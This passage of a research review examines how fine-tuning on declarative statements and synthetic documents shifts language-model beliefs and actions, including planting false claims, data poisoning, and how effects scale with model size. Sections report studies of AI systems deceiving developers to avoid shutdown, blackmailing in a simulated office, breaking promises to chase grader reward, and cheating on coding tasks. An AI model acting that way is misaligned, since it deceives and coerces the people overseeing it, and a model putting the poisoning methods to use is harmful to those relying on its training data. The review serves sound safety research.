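Even so, scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If a claim's share of clear answers rose from 5% to 80% on a typical question, the log odds would rise by about 4.3 nats, roughly three times the average shift of 1.46 nats for teachers in Llama-2 7B. The planted claims probably moved predictions further, as one would expect with far more text and no opposing demonstrations.

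The models were also larger and newer than Llama-2 7B, and these experiments can't show how much each difference contributed. One could test the effect of the number of documents by writing thousands about Italy's female teachers, adding them to the original profiles in increasing numbers, and measuring how the log odds of "Female" change.

### Poisoning a model with plain statements

Meinke and Evans speculated that attackers could poison a model by planting declarative statements in its training data instead of examples of the behaviour they want. Their results suggest that a few hundred such sentences would have little effect against conflicting demonstrations. The SDF results make this attack more worrying for plausible falsehoods, which people checking the data are also most likely to miss.

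Labelling the documents as false may not do much to stop a model from learning their claims. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others, although before fine-tuning the model easily recognized the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

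An attacker would usually have much less control than these researchers, who chose all of the fine-tuning data and devoted half of the documents to a single claim. Someone who added the same 40,000 documents to a training set of trillions of tokens would supply only a tiny fraction of it, and the SDF experiments don't show whether that would be enough to teach the model the claim.

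## How far a taught fact changes related predictions and tasks

Someone who came to believe that cakes bake at 450°F might also expect bakeries to have higher energy bills. Slocum and colleagues found that planted claims can affect a model's Fermi estimates in this way, but they wrote the questions so that the claim would matter. Other experiments have tested statements that a claim makes only somewhat more likely, and tasks that never mention the claim. The effect usually shrinks as the test becomes less closely related to the training text, with some large exceptions.

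### Statements that a false fact makes more likely

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes fine-tuning Llama-3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on one false claim at a time, using documents from Wang and colleagues' study. There were 40,000 documents with wrong instructions for baking cakes, 60,000 about the discovery of a dwarf planet in 2024, and 80,000 in which the results of mathematical expressions depend on location.

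For each claim, a language model wrote 20 "downstream" statements that the claim should make more likely but not certain. One such statement for the dwarf planet claim is "School curricula in 2025 have been updated in the natural sciences". The test set also had 20 negations of such statements, which the claim should make less likely, and 20 unrelated control statements.

The researcher didn't ask the models whether the statements were true, but used a probe to read this from their internal activations:

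1. The model processes simple statements known to be true or false, such as "The word 'y' means 'and'" (a Spanish translation). Its middle layer represents each one as a list of a few thousand numbers.
2. The researcher averages the lists for the true statements and the lists for the false ones, then subtracts the second average from the first. The result, *w*, is the direction that separates true from false.
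3. For a new statement with activations *a*, the probe multiplies each number in *w* by the matching number in *a* and adds up the products. The sigmoid function turns the total into a reading between 0 (false) and 1 (true).

On Llama-3 8B, a probe built from the translations averaged 93.5% accuracy on two other kinds of statement, about the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. But the readings are only a rough measure of belief, because nothing in this procedure ensures that statements with a reading of 0.8 are true 80% of the time. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, yet before fine-tuning, the 3B model's average readings for the dwarf planet's downstream statements and their negations added up to 1.20.

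The table gives the change in the average reading after fine-tuning, with the starting value in brackets.

| Claim and model | Planted claim | Downstream statements | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes, 3B | +0.53 (0.27) | +0.27 (0.48) | −0.06 (0.40) |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | +0.05 (0.94) | +0.05 (0.82) | 0.00 (0.38) |
| Mathematics, 3B | +0.21 (0.68) | +0.10 (0.64) | −0.22 (0.59) |
| **Average, 3B** | **+0.26** | **+0.14** | **−0.09** |
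| Cakes, 8B | +0.38 (0.09) | −0.02 (0.47) | −0.05 (0.40) |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | +0.09 (0.85) | −0.06 (0.68) | −0.03 (0.29) |
| Mathematics, 8B | +0.54 (0.40) | +0.16 (0.44) | −0.26 (0.54) |
| **Average, 8B** | **+0.34** | **+0.03** | **−0.11** |

In the 3B model, predictions about the downstream statements shifted about half as much as predictions about the planted claims. In the 8B model, they shifted less than a tenth as much, and only the mathematics claim clearly affected predictions about its downstream statements. That claim had the most documents and is also the most sweeping, so it is hard to know which of these made the difference.

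It is also unclear how much the model's predictions for the downstream statements should have changed. The discovery of a dwarf planet is weak evidence that schools have changed their curricula, so even a perfect reasoner might barely change its estimate. There is no rough target here like the 90% implied by "almost all" in the teacher experiment.

### Could a general drift explain the readings?

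Training on falsehoods might simply weaken the model's distinction between true and false, which would pull all extreme readings towards the middle. Some results fit this explanation. Downstream statements that started with low readings rose the most, and those that started with high readings tended to fall. The models also became worse at separating obvious truths ("The Great Wall of China is in China") from obvious falsehoods ("Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games"). The gap between the average readings for these two groups fell from 0.86 to 0.76–0.79 in the 3B model, and from 0.88 to 0.67–0.78 in the 8B model.

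The control statements are evidence against this explanation. A general pull towards 0.5 should have affected them too, but their changes showed no systematic relation to their starting values. Stronger evidence is that some of the other readings moved away from 0.5, which such a pull can't cause. In the 3B model, the average reading for downstream statements ended further from 0.5 than it started for all three claims. In the 8B model, the negations for the mathematics claim went from 0.54 to 0.28.

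A drift in one direction is harder to rule out. In the 3B model, the readings for obvious falsehoods rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18, while those for obvious truths hardly changed. In the 8B model, the readings for obvious truths fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, while those for obvious falsehoods hardly changed. So the 3B model may have drifted towards "true" and the 8B model towards "false". This would exaggerate the rise in readings for downstream statements in the 3B model and hide some of it in the 8B model.

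We can use the negations to correct roughly for drift. If drift moves the downstream statements and their negations by the same amount, subtracting the negations' change from the statements' change removes it, and half of the difference is the average movement in the expected direction. This is 0.12 for the 3B model and 0.07 for the 8B model, which are much closer together than the uncorrected 0.14 and 0.03. The mathematics claim accounts for all of the 8B model's 0.07, because the movements for the other two claims offset each other.

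The falsehoods may not have caused the smaller gap between truths and falsehoods. Fine-tuning the 8B model on mathematics problems lowered the gap to 0.75, about as much as fine-tuning it on the false claims did. Fine-tuning it on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap almost unchanged.

### Opinions in conversations and facts in documents

Probe readings don't show what a model will do, but the workshop paper *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* tested behaviour. After fine-tuning on political conversations, models were tested with direct political questions, questions about their broader worldview, and a task that measured gender bias. The effect of the conversations weakened as the tests moved further from the training topics, but still appeared in the gender-bias task. Fine-tuning on factual documents didn't influence behaviour in other tasks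 or even change answers to loosely related questions.

The two sets of tests differed in format, and may also have differed in how closely they were related to the training topics. Political opinions and attitudes to gender often go together in ordinary text, so a model that has learned to express conservative opinions has some basis for changing its answers about gender. A fact about factory farming has less definite consequences, since people can accept it and still recommend a chicken recipe. A model that doesn't change its behaviour may therefore still have learned the fact.

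Other comparisons of documents with conversations give conflicting results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either documents or question-and-answer pairs that favoured compassion towards animals. On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the other scored 40%. But the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant training text, about 27 times as many as the answers. After further training on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they were practically equal.

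Brazilek and Tidmarsh separately compared a model trained on documents about animal welfare with one trained on documents about urban density. The animal-welfare model also showed more compassion towards humans, whom its documents never mentioned. This effect remained after later instruction training, so an effect on a related topic isn't always the first to disappear.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, converted documents about Anthropic's principles for its Claude models into chats with the same content. Models trained on the documents did better on tests of factual recall, but the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that models generalized knowledge much better from questions and answers than from articles. Neither format seems better in general, so a simple weakness of documents can't explain the workshop paper's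 result.

### Stories about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether reading about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, which let them control what the models read about AI. They wrote questions in which an AI assistant chooses between an aligned action, which respects its developers' intentions, and a misaligned one, such as deceiving those developers to avoid being shut down.

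They also generated thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources. In these documents, an AI system faces a choice similar to the one in the question. The documents included news stories, research papers and film summaries, and made up about 1% of the training text. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

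| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook questions. The documents about aligned AI had a large effect on both. In log odds, the fall from 45% to 9% on the article questions is about 2.1 nats, and the fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is about 2.3. This effect shows no sign of weakening on the textbook questions, but they were still fairly close to the training text. They had the same two-option format as the article questions and concerned the same kinds of dilemma.

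OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests for effects on tasks less closely related to the taught material. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. Korbak and colleagues took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI and another on 230,000 documents about misaligned AI. Each set had about 340 million tokens. A third copy got neither set. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

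The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions. OpenAI reports that Tice and colleagues' own models gave roughly 60% aligned answers after training on documents about misaligned AI and 75% after documents about aligned AI. In OpenAI's models, the gap was smaller than 15 points and all the scores were much higher. The table above implies 49% and 91% for article questions, so the 60% and 75% probably refer to other versions of Tice and colleagues' models, which were trained with the documents added at different stages.

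The two effects may have been closer in log odds than in percentage points. Going from 60% to 75% is a shift of about 0.7 nats, and so is going from 90% to 95%.

The gap mostly disappeared on other tests. In five of seven chat evaluations, which covered behaviors such as deception and sabotage of oversight, the model trained on good AI conduct and the one trained on bad conduct scored about the same. In one of the other two, the model trained on bad conduct behaved better. On all seven, both models did at least as well as the one trained without extra documents, so reading about AI alignment might have helped regardless of how the AI systems in the documents behaved. On tests in which the models worked as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

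OpenAI reports that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training. Reasoning training can't fully explain the fading, because the same models still differed on the multiple-choice questions. The effects also seem to be weaker on tests less closely related to the documents, although the tests differ in format and difficulty too.

### Are these stories comparable to stated facts?

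The documents in the last two studies are mostly stories and invented reports, so these studies don't test the effect of stated facts very directly. In one document, an AI monitor called Astra chooses honesty over deception. A model could learn what Astra did without having any reason to act the same way. Like demonstrations, the documents show examples of conduct, but not in the format of an assistant's reply.

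With that caveat, training in the Llama, workshop and OpenAI experiments had the clearest effect on tests closest to the training text, and a weaker or less consistent effect on more distant ones. In the Llama experiment, the more distant statements followed less certainly from the claim but were measured in the same way, whereas in the other two experiments the test changed from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The workshop paper's political conversations and OpenAI's blackmail test are partial exceptions, because training affected both in the expected direction even though they were fairly distant from the training text.

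The most important counterexample also involves blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on documents about its principles and on stories about AI systems that followed them. The training reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a simulated office where it could blackmail someone. The stories were not about blackmail or similar tests, and the improvement in alignment persisted through later reinforcement learning (training that rewards desirable outputs).

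The model trained on aligned conduct also did better on OpenAI's blackmail test, so this result conflicts less with OpenAI's than it appears to. The documents also differed. Kutasov and colleagues explained the character Claude itself should have, which is more clearly relevant to how Claude should behave than Tice and colleagues' descriptions of what AI systems did in particular situations.

### Knowing a rule without following it

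A model's answers to direct questions can be a poor guide to how it will act. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. Some clerks follow a charter, with rules such as giving priority to crews that have had fewer voyages that year. Others choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest.

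When the charter and the lowest price later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet the two versions answered questions about the charter about equally well, and their answers were about equally likely to express a preference for following rules over making a profit. A test based only on such questions would have missed a difference of about 4 nats in the log-odds of following the charter.

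Baines and colleagues also tested two of the charter's seven clauses that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples, which makes them similar to unrealized descriptions. GLM-4.5-Air followed these clauses 53% of the time after training on the charter, compared with 19% after training on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, the rates were 37% and 26%. In log odds, these gains are about 1.6 and 0.5 nats, roughly the range that Meinke and Evans found for teachers with only a few thousand tokens per country.

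Even these gains depended partly on worked examples in the documents, which showed clerks applying the two clauses. When the researchers replaced those documents with the same amount of text that only described clerks following the clauses, the gains shrank in both models.

### When a taught fact does change an action

A taught fact can greatly change what a model does if the model's choice depends on that fact. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues taught copies of OpenAI's o3 opposite claims about its grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave the models a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

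A version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning, which included no safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set of documents and 9% of the time after the second. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. In log odds, the difference is about 4.2 nats for the later version and 0.7 for the earlier one. The researchers conclude that the later version's actions depended more on what the grader rewards. The same documents can therefore have a small or large effect on a model's actions depending on its goals, even if it learns the claim equally well.

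Comparing opposite claims was necessary because both sets of documents made the earlier version keep its promise more often than before, presumably by drawing attention to honesty. The balanced descriptions in Meinke and Evans's experiments serve the same purpose.

*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a "saliency problem": models recalled planted facts when asked directly but didn't use them in other tasks where they were relevant. One remedy was to write training documents closer to the task. For a test that involves rewriting TypeScript code, a document might link the planted rule to TypeScript instead of to programming in general. The most effective remedy was to put the test prompts at the start of the training documents, but this badly damaged some models' ability to chat.

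These remedies work by making the training text more like the test, so they can't show that a model will use a fact in situations nobody anticipated. The researchers also dropped the special marker that Slocum and colleagues put before each document to stop models from bringing up planted facts in unrelated conversations. Making a fact easier to retrieve in distantly related tasks may therefore also make the model mention it where it isn't relevant.

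## Whether the effect grows with model size

Meinke and Evans expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, because Berglund and colleagues had found that larger models were better at acting on them. They designed the teacher experiment partly to test this, using models with 0.4 billion to 175 billion weights. The effect grew very little with size. Several other experiments found growth with size, but most of them used a harder task than choosing between "Male" and "Female".

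### The teacher experiment across sizes

The table gives the average direction-adjusted effect (DAE) in nats for every model that Meinke and Evans trained on the teacher profiles. Each average comes from eight runs, except for davinci-002, which had four.

| Model | Weights | Unrealized only | With realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 0.56 |
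| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| davinci-002 | not stated | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2 7B | 7 billion | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| Llama-2 13B | 13 billion | 0.99 | 1.12 |

Davinci has about 440 times as many weights as ada. With unrealized descriptions alone, its average shift is 0.52 nats, which is 0.21 larger than ada's 0.31. For a country where the described gender starts at 20%, ada's shift would raise the probability to 25% and davinci's would raise it to 30%. With realized descriptions added, davinci's average shift is only 0.03 nats larger, and both models would reach about 32%.

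Even the 0.21-nat increase could be noise. If every model's runs varied as much as the four davinci runs with the ±0.24 interval, the difference between two eight-run averages would also have an interval of about ±0.24, so the interval around 0.21 would include zero. The two halves of davinci's eight runs may also have averaged 0.69 and 0.35. The increase from ada to davinci would then be 0.38 nats using the first half and 0.04 using the second.

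Because of the same uncertainty, the experiment can't rule out that the effect grows slowly with model size. A straight line fitted to the four GPT-3 models rises by about 0.10 nats for each tenfold increase in size with unrealized descriptions, and by about 0.02 with realized ones. Meinke and Evans don't give the size of davinci-002, so it can't extend the series. Its intervals of about ±0.4 are also too wide to show whether it differs from davinci.

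The series with realized descriptions is flatter because realized descriptions helped the small models most. They doubled the effect in ada and tripled it in babbage, but added only 0.12 to 0.15 nats in the four larger models. This is the clearest sign in any of the three experiments that realized descriptions help. It's odd that it appears in the weakest models, since one might expect larger models to be better at noticing that descriptions predict the profiles.

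### Llama-2 against GPT-3

Model family mattered much more than size. Llama-2 7B is about as large as curie, but its effect is 1.10 nats larger, which is about five times the difference between ada's and davinci's effects. Its effect is also nearly three times davinci's, though it has one twenty-fifth as many weights.

Training settings may account for much of this gap. Meinke and Evans trained the Llama models in batches of 128 examples, at a constant learning rate (which controls how much each batch changes the weights). Four passes through the 300 profiles and 1,200 descriptions come to about 47 updates. They don't report the settings for GPT-3, which they trained through OpenAI's service. The gap could also have other causes, since Llama-2 is newer than GPT-3 and Meta trained it on several times as much text.

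The fine-tuning settings could also distort the comparison among GPT-3 models. According to Berglund and colleagues, who used the same service, users set the learning rate as a multiple of the pretraining rate, which OpenAI keeps secret. Developers usually pretrain larger models at lower learning rates. If Meinke and Evans used the same multiple throughout, davinci may have been fine-tuned at a lower learning rate than ada, which could hide some growth in the effect with model size.

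The two Llama models were fine-tuned with identical settings, and the larger one showed the smaller effect. This is some evidence that the effect doesn't grow with model size, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a learning rate that suits a 7-billion-parameter model may not suit a 13-billion-parameter one. Meinke and Evans didn't have enough computing power to fine-tune larger Llama models.

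### Growth in the harder tests

Model size mattered more in some of the tests that changed the place names or the gender words. When the descriptions avoided "male" and "female", the effect of unrealized descriptions rose with size across the GPT-3 series, from 0.02 nats in ada to 0.13 in babbage, 0.29 in curie and 0.35 in davinci. The effect in ada apparently depended on the exact words, while davinci kept two-thirds of its original effect. When realized descriptions were added, the effect again varied little with size, at 0.31, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.38 nats.

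The larger models also did better when the prompt named a capital instead of the country. The table shows how much of each model's original effect remained.

| Model | Unrealized only | With realized |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-3 curie | 25% | 28% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 60% | 58% |
| Llama-2 7B | 24% | 22% |
| Llama-2 13B | 46% | 41% |

Babbage's 67% is probably a fluke, since its original effect was only 0.18 nats and a small error in that figure changes the percentage a lot. Excluding Babbage, the largest model in each family carried over about twice as much of the effect as the smaller ones, probably because larger models know more capitals. The researchers drew countries at random, and a small model that easily connects Rome with Italy may not know that Ouagadougou is in Burkina Faso.

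When the descriptions named only cities and the prompt named the country, the effect rose only from 0.18 nats in ada to 0.22 in davinci. If the whole explanation were that larger models are better at applying a description to a related place, we would expect the same pattern here as before. The evidence for that explanation is therefore mixed, even within this one experiment.

### Larger models act on descriptions more often

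Berglund and colleagues found that the effect grew much more clearly with model size in their experiments with invented chatbots. Their training set had 300 phrasings of each chatbot's description, plus 50 demonstrations for each of three extra chatbots, which served as realized descriptions. They then tested the models on seven chatbots that had no demonstrations. The table shows how often the models performed the described task, on average and for three of the tasks.

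| Model | All seven tasks | Repeat a fixed phrase | Give a country's calling code | Give the opposite of a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 curie | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 37% | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 22% | 76% | 0% | 51% |
| LLaMA-1 13B | 23% | 98% | 0% | 31% |

Davinci's 37% is higher than the 17% it scored without any demonstrations. Davinci also beat ada with all seven prompt formats the researchers tried, although it scored only 5% and 8% with two of them. Scores also grew with model size on a separate set of tasks that the researchers chose by an automatic procedure.

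Two tasks, calling codes and opposites, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the improvement from ada to davinci. No GPT-3 model of any size answered in German or gave deliberately wrong answers with this prompt format.

The evidence that the effect grows with model size is weaker for LLaMA-1 than the paper's summary suggests. Berglund and colleagues report that performance improved with size in both families, but the averages for the two LLaMA models differ by only about one percentage point. The 13B model was better than the other at repeating the phrase but worse at opposites.

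The GPT-3 and LLaMA families aren't comparable here either, because the researchers trained GPT-3 in batches of 8 documents and LLaMA in batches of 512 or 1,024. One pass through 3,150 documents would therefore take about 390 updates for GPT-3 and at most seven for LLaMA.

### Trusting a source and recognizing a chatbot

In the experiments with tagged definitions, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models answered more questions correctly and distinguished more between the reliable and unreliable tags. The difference between the tags was noticeable only in models with about 1 billion parameters or more. In GPT-Neo, another series of open models, this difference appeared in the larger models for questions about famous people, but only in the largest for harder questions about books and films.

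The researchers expected this because their task depends on facts that small models may not know. A model has to know that Socrates didn't live in the UK to notice that the definition "abc is Socrates" clashes with an answer placing abc there. Their simpler experiment, in which each alias stood for a number, supports this explanation. It required no outside knowledge, and a model with only 19 million weights (not counting those that represent the tokens), trained from scratch, learned to distinguish the tags. The effect was weak but highly significant over 50 runs. A model therefore doesn't need a billion weights to treat sources differently, although it may need that many to know the facts in the main task.

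*Out-of-Context Abduction* reports a difference between two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers fine-tuned both on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that start with vowels. They then placed examples of one chatbot's behaviour in the conversation, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name, so the model had to work backwards from the behaviour to the description.

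GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time without examples and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, a shift of about 1.7 nats. GPT-4o failed with the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give Axolotl's name. GPT-4o mini didn't reliably name any of the three.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the models to behave like Axolotl over seven rounds, each with more words that start with vowels than the last. The copy of GPT-4o that had learned the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while a copy that had not needed all seven. For GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

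The researchers suggest that GPT-4o did better because it has more weights. This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's size and may also have trained them differently. GPT-4o succeeded with only one of three chatbots, and the comparison covers only two models, so this is weak evidence for a general trend.

### Which training texts matter to larger models

The experiments so far compare models trained with and without certain texts. Influence functions instead estimate, without retraining, how much a model's prediction would change if one training example counted more or less in training. Grosse and colleagues applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). According to Meinke and Evans, Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential examples for smaller models often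 just shared strings of words with the prompt, while those for larger models were related to it in meaning.

This fits the test without "male" and "female", where ada hardly responded and davinci did. But descriptions wouldn't necessarily gain influence relative to demonstrations as models grow, because demonstrations can also be related in meaning to a prompt, as a profile of a teacher from Spain is to a prompt about Italy. If larger models rely more on meaning, both kinds of text could gain influence, and the balance between them might hardly change.

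### Planted claims across sizes

Developers who want to plant claims in a model have the opposite worry, that larger or more capable models will be less affected by the training. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting their four egregious claims, such as the inverse-cube law of gravity, in three Anthropic models of increasing capability: Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall acceptance of the claims stayed roughly constant.

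The test was repeated on OpenAI's GPT models and on a series of models that shared the same architecture and training text and differed only in scale. Like the Pythia models, that series allows a cleaner comparison of sizes than commercial models, which may differ in many other ways. In each case, scores on two tests that presented the true and false versions together stayed flat or rose with size.

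These results don't rule out an effect of size. A larger model may learn more from the same documents, but it has probably also learned more physics already, which would make it less likely to adopt an inverse-cube law. These two influences could roughly cancel out. Testing claims that don't contradict the model's earlier training would isolate the first influence, but the researchers compared model sizes using only the egregious claims.

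### Why the studies disagree

In the teacher experiment, some descriptions conflicted with a pattern in the profiles, an obvious difference from Berglund and colleagues' chatbots, which had no opposing examples. If larger models respond more to both descriptions and demonstrations, we might see the effect of descriptions grow with model size only when demonstrations are absent or agree with them.

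However, only two of the six described countries in each run had opposing demonstrations. If larger models responded much more strongly to the other four descriptions, the average should have risen, unless the response in the two conflicting countries fell. The response had less room to grow in the two countries where the profiles agreed with the description, but the two Asian countries had no pattern to limit the response. The other studies don't fit this explanation either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found growth although half of their first-stage definitions conflicted with the answers, and Wang and colleagues found little or no growth although their fine-tuning data contained no opposing examples.

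The choice of measure probably matters more, because accuracy can make a small difference in log odds look like a new ability. Suppose the correct answer starts 2.1 nats below the most likely wrong answer in both a small model and a large one. If descriptions add 2.0 nats in the small model and 2.2 in the large one, only the large model's answer will change.

An accuracy score also includes any general advantage the larger model has, while the DAE removes it. But Wang and colleagues' results show that the effect doesn't always grow with model size when whole answers are scored, so the choice of measure can't be the only reason.

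Differences in knowledge and skill explain more of the results. The teacher experiment requires little knowledge beyond which continent a country is on, and the answer is one of two words seen hundreds of times in training. Even ada learned the regional pattern from the profiles. To act as the calling-code chatbot, a model has to recall the description, work out what it requires and recall the code for Zimbabwe. A larger model has an advantage at each step, even if the description has no more influence on it than on a smaller one.

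To check whether larger models were just better at the tasks, Berglund and colleagues put the task descriptions in the prompt, so that the models didn't have to remember them from training. The smaller GPT-3 models still did worse. From curie to davinci, performance improved more with the description in the prompt than from memory. Some of the growth in their main experiment therefore reflects a better ability to do the tasks, though the researchers couldn't determine how much.

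An experiment with the invented chatbots could test the two explanations together. For each model size, it would compare the log odds of the correct answer with and without the descriptions in the training data, using only questions that the model can already answer when the prompt contains the instruction. If the shift still grew with size, larger models would be using the trained descriptions more, not just doing the tasks better.

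### Meinke and Evans's conclusion, and newer models

Meinke and Evans found no clear trend with model size, so they concluded in 2023 that models reasoning from descriptions in this way was not currently a cause for concern. They recommended continuing to monitor it as models improve.

Their conclusion is reasonable for the GPT-3 series. At 0.10 nats per tenfold increase in size, a model 100 times larger than davinci would shift by only about 0.2 nats more. But this trend is a poor forecast for newer models, which differ from GPT-3 in more than size. A much smaller Llama-2 model, with different pretraining and fine-tuning, showed a far larger effect.

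Nobody seems to have published a replication of their design on models from 2025 or 2026. In the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues, the gains for charter clauses that the later examples never covered were about 1.6 nats in a model with 110 billion weights and 0.5 in one with 27 billion. This is consistent with the effect growing with size, but the models came from different developers, and the documents included worked examples. Nguyen and colleagues compare descriptions with demonstrations in newer models such as Qwen3.5 9B, but they put both in the prompt, so their results don't show what a model does with descriptions it was trained on.

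Repeating the experiment would be useful even without a frontier model. The Pythia models come in many sizes, all trained on the same text, so using them would avoid the pretraining differences that complicate the comparison of GPT-3 with Llama-2. The experimenter would still have to try several learning rates at each size and run each model more than eight times. With 32 runs per model, and if results varied between runs as much as davinci's did, the interval for a difference between two sizes would shrink to about ±0.12 nats, narrow enough to detect an increase of 0.21 nats.

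## Why the effect is consistent but small

The effect barely grew with model size in the teacher experiment, so model size is probably not the main reason the effect is small. Meinke and Evans don't settle on another reason, but at least five are plausible, and they could all be partly right. The demonstrations may compete with the descriptions. The training data may give the model little reason to rely on the descriptions. The model has to use the descriptions without writing out any steps. Fine-tuning may be an inflexible way to learn facts, and the models may have had too little of it. We also need to explain why such a small effect usually went in the stated direction.

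### Competition from the demonstrations

Profiles of French and Spanish teachers are evidence about Italian teachers too. A few demonstrations can also outweigh a lot of text. In the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues, contrary examples made up only 2% of the fine-tuning data but largely stopped the model from following the charter, despite all the documents about clerks who followed it.

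The teacher profiles also follow a pattern that may be unusually easy to extend. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models already know, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned models on the labels of some places and tested them on others. Across 70 relations and 11 models, the models generalized best when a simple linear classifier could read the original answer from their activations before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model, and it was still at least 0.70 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts and for three other properties of the relations.

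The regional pattern in the teacher profiles has the same form, with "mostly men" in place of "crab". If continents are easy to read from a model's activations, the profiles can change its predictions for all European countries at once. A description of Italy, however, has to change the prediction for Italy alone, against that pattern.

However, competition doesn't fully explain why the effect is small. If a model combined independent evidence by Bayes' rule, the descriptions would add the same number of nats to the log odds whatever starting point the demonstrations set. Competition would then explain why the probability of "Sure" stays below 2% for medical questions, but not why the descriptions add only 0.58 nats. The results for davinci don't fit a simple competition account either. The demonstrations left predictions about the weather in November and December fairly uncertain, yet the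 descriptions had a smaller effect there (0.34 nats) than on predictions about teachers (0.52 nats).

Competition could still reduce the shift in nats if the pattern made the description less believable. Suppose a model gives the sentence about Italy a probability *q* of being true. If it is true, 90% of teachers are women, and otherwise the regional 20% applies. The model's prediction is then 0.2 + 0.7*q*. Davinci's average shift would raise the prediction from 20% to about 30%, which corresponds to a *q* of 14%. For Llama-2 7B, *q* would be 45%. Both values seem reasonable for an unsourced claim that contradicts the pattern in neighbouring countries.

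The same calculation for a body part gives a *q* of less than 1%, because a rule that the model fully accepted would make "Sure" almost certain. Doubts about whether the sentence is true don't easily explain such a low value. The model may instead not apply a rule for chatbots in general to its own replies.

### Little reason to rely on descriptions

Without realized descriptions, nothing in the fine-tuning data connects the descriptions with the demonstrations, so a model could learn to predict both as unrelated kinds of text. If this is the main reason the effect is small, adding realized descriptions should make it much larger, because the data would then include examples that match the statements.

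We can estimate how much correct statements about demonstrated items would lead an ideal reasoner to trust a new statement. Suppose the reasoner starts by considering every rate of true statements from 0% to 100% equally likely. A new statement then has a 50% chance of being true and supplies no evidence. Now suppose the reasoner sees 24 statements about the 24 demonstrated items in the medical experiment, all of them correct. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next statement is true is (24 + 1)/(24 + 2), or 96%, so it supplies ln 25, or about 3.2 nats, of evidence.

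Realized descriptions made no detectable difference for medical questions. For teachers, they added less than 0.4 nats even in the small GPT-3 models, which gained the most.

Evans used this result in an online discussion of the paper. A reader had suggested that training might approximate Bayesian reasoning, in which case the shifts would reflect the strength of the evidence. Evans replied that it was unclear how to define the ideal answer, since it might depend on everything in the pretraining data, but gave two reasons to doubt that the models were close to it:

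- GPT-3 and Llama-2 responded differently to the same task, although their general abilities are fairly similar.
- Realized descriptions should have mattered a lot to a Bayesian, and their effect seemed too small.

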